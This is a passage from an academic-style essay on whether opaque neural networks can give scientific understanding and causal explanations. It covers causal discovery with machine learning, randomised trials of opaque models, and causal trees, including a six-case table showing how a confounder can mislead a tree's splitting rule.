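Räz and Beisbart point out that researchers can't fully explain why neural networks succeed on new cases. In one experiment, networks that did well on ordinary images could also memorise images with randomly shuffled labels. Since they could evidently have memorised the correctly labelled images too, it is puzzling that they learned something more general. Unless scientists know what a network relies on, they can't rule out that it succeeds through accidental correlations, in which case it would not explain the phenomenon. Räz and Beisbart accept that networks can provide weaker kinds of understanding, such as knowledge of correlations and ideas for further research.

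Sullivan's own cases support Räz and Beisbart's claim that link uncertainty and opacity are not separate obstacles. Deep Patient predicted uncomplicated diabetes poorly. Its makers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the number of tests carried little information. That suggests the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions. The network that predicted sexual orientation relied partly on grooming and the conventions of dating photographs. In both cases, people learned how weak the link was by learning something about what the model used.

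But the checkerboard supports Sullivan's more important point for readers of simple models, that a person can understand every step of a model, such as the loan formula, and still need separate evidence that the world works the same way.

### Causal results without a readable model

That evidence can come from models that nobody can interpret. Buijsman, in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, argues that machine learning can produce causal explanations when researchers build it for that purpose. They first find a causal graph, which shows which variables affect which, and then estimate the size of each effect, for instance with double machine learning. Neural networks can help with both stages.

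Programs find causal arrows partly by testing which variables are independent. Suppose A and C are unrelated overall, but each is related to B. If B caused them both, or if the causes ran in a chain from A through B to C, then A and C would normally be related too. So B must be a common effect, and both arrows point to it. One method trains a network to distinguish real data from artificial data in which two variables are independent once a third is known. If the network can't distinguish them, the two variables probably have no direct connection. With only two variables, independence tests can't show which one causes the other.

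Other programs score many candidate graphs by how well they fit the data. They always return a complete graph, but it may be wrong. Buijsman describes a method that uses competing neural networks and gives different graphs on different runs. In 100 runs, it found one true arrow 54 times and reversed it 35 times. It also included one false arrow in 95 of the runs, so repeating the analysis would not have exposed that error. The method still did better than many that don't use neural networks.

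Ordinary predictive models can't replace these purpose-built ones. Researchers have developed ways to extract causal equations from a predictive network, but Buijsman expects these equations to omit confounders and often to be wrong, so they are only candidates for testing. The purpose-built networks are opaque, but the graph they help to produce may have five variables and a few arrows, so scientists can get a readable causal explanation of the world without any explanation of the model that found it.

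A randomised trial can establish a causal effect without even a causal graph. Suppose a group of hospitals has an opaque model that recommends who should go to intensive care, and randomly assigns 20,000 patients to care with or without it. If 800 of 10,000 patients die with the model and 1,000 of 10,000 die without it, the difference is about five standard errors, so using the model almost certainly saved lives. This is a causal finding about the world, even though the doctors may not know which features the model relied on. But the trial doesn't show why the model helped, or whether it would help in hospitals with different patients.

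### Trees built to estimate effects

*Learning Interpretable Models with Causal Guarantees* (Kim and Bastani, 2019) treats interpretability and causal validity as separate requirements and tries to meet both in one model. The method first trains an opaque model to estimate how each person would do with and without a treatment. It then trains a readable model on those estimates, treating them as if they came from a randomised trial. The readable model can be only as good as the estimates. If sicker patients are more likely to get a drug and the records don't show who was sicker, the opaque model may underestimate the drug's benefit, and the readable model will repeat the error in a form that is easier to believe.

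A causal tree estimates effects directly. Since nobody can observe a treatment's effect on one person, the program estimates the effect in each group as the average outcome of treated people minus the average outcome of untreated people. In a common version, it picks the split that makes the estimates in the two new groups differ most. With group sizes n₁ and n₂ and estimated effects τ₁ and τ₂, the first split maximises

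$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{(n_1+n_2)^2}\,(\tau_1-\tau_2)^2$$

A causal tree might show that a drug helps people under 60 but not others. A causal forest averages many such trees. In *Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification for Interpretable Causal Effect Estimation*, Ter-Minassian, Szlak and colleagues (2024) describe the forest as no longer interpretable, but also found that a single causal tree gave badly biased estimates. Choosing between a tree and a forest is therefore like choosing between a readable and an opaque predictive model.

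A readable causal tree can also mislead in a way of its own. Ihlo and Behr (2026), in *Splitting the Difference*, give an example with six cases, in which the treatment has no effect on anyone:

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Outcome | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Feature A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

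Feature A determines the outcome and is also more common among treated cases, so it is a confounder. The treated cases average 1.17 and the untreated ones 0.83, which makes the treatment look helpful. Splitting on A would correct this, because the estimated effect is then zero in both groups. But the program scores splits by how much the effect differs between groups, so this split scores zero. Splitting on B gives an estimated effect of 0.5 for the first four cases and zero for the last two, which scores 0.056. The program therefore splits on B, and anyone who reads the tree will conclude that the treatment works for people without feature B.

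Ihlo and Behr add a second criterion, which rewards splits that change the estimated average effect. Splitting on A changes that estimate from 0.33 to zero, so their program chooses A and labels the split as a correction for bias rather than a difference in how well the treatment works. Other researchers handle confounders with a step like double machine learning before growing a forest, but the result is harder to read.

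Ter-Minassian and colleagues built a tree for a different purpose, to find groups in which treatment is close to random. At each step, their program finds the feature on which treated and untreated people differ most. If treated patients are 70 on average and untreated patients are 60, it may split on age so that it compares patients of similar ages. It also marks groups in which almost everyone or almost no one got the treatment, and makes no estimate for them. The pneumonia patients with asthma would be such a group if all of them went to intensive care. A doctor could see from the tree, but not from a single average effect, that the estimate doesn't apply to these patients.

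They argue that readability is especially valuable here because nobody can check an estimated effect against the true one for a real person, so people have to judge whether the model makes sense. That is a reason to want a readable causal model, but the judgement depends on what the reader already knows. Like Ihlo and Behr's tree, this one assumes that the data include every confounder. In the six-case example, if the data set lacked feature A, the tree would split only on B, and nothing in it would look wrong.
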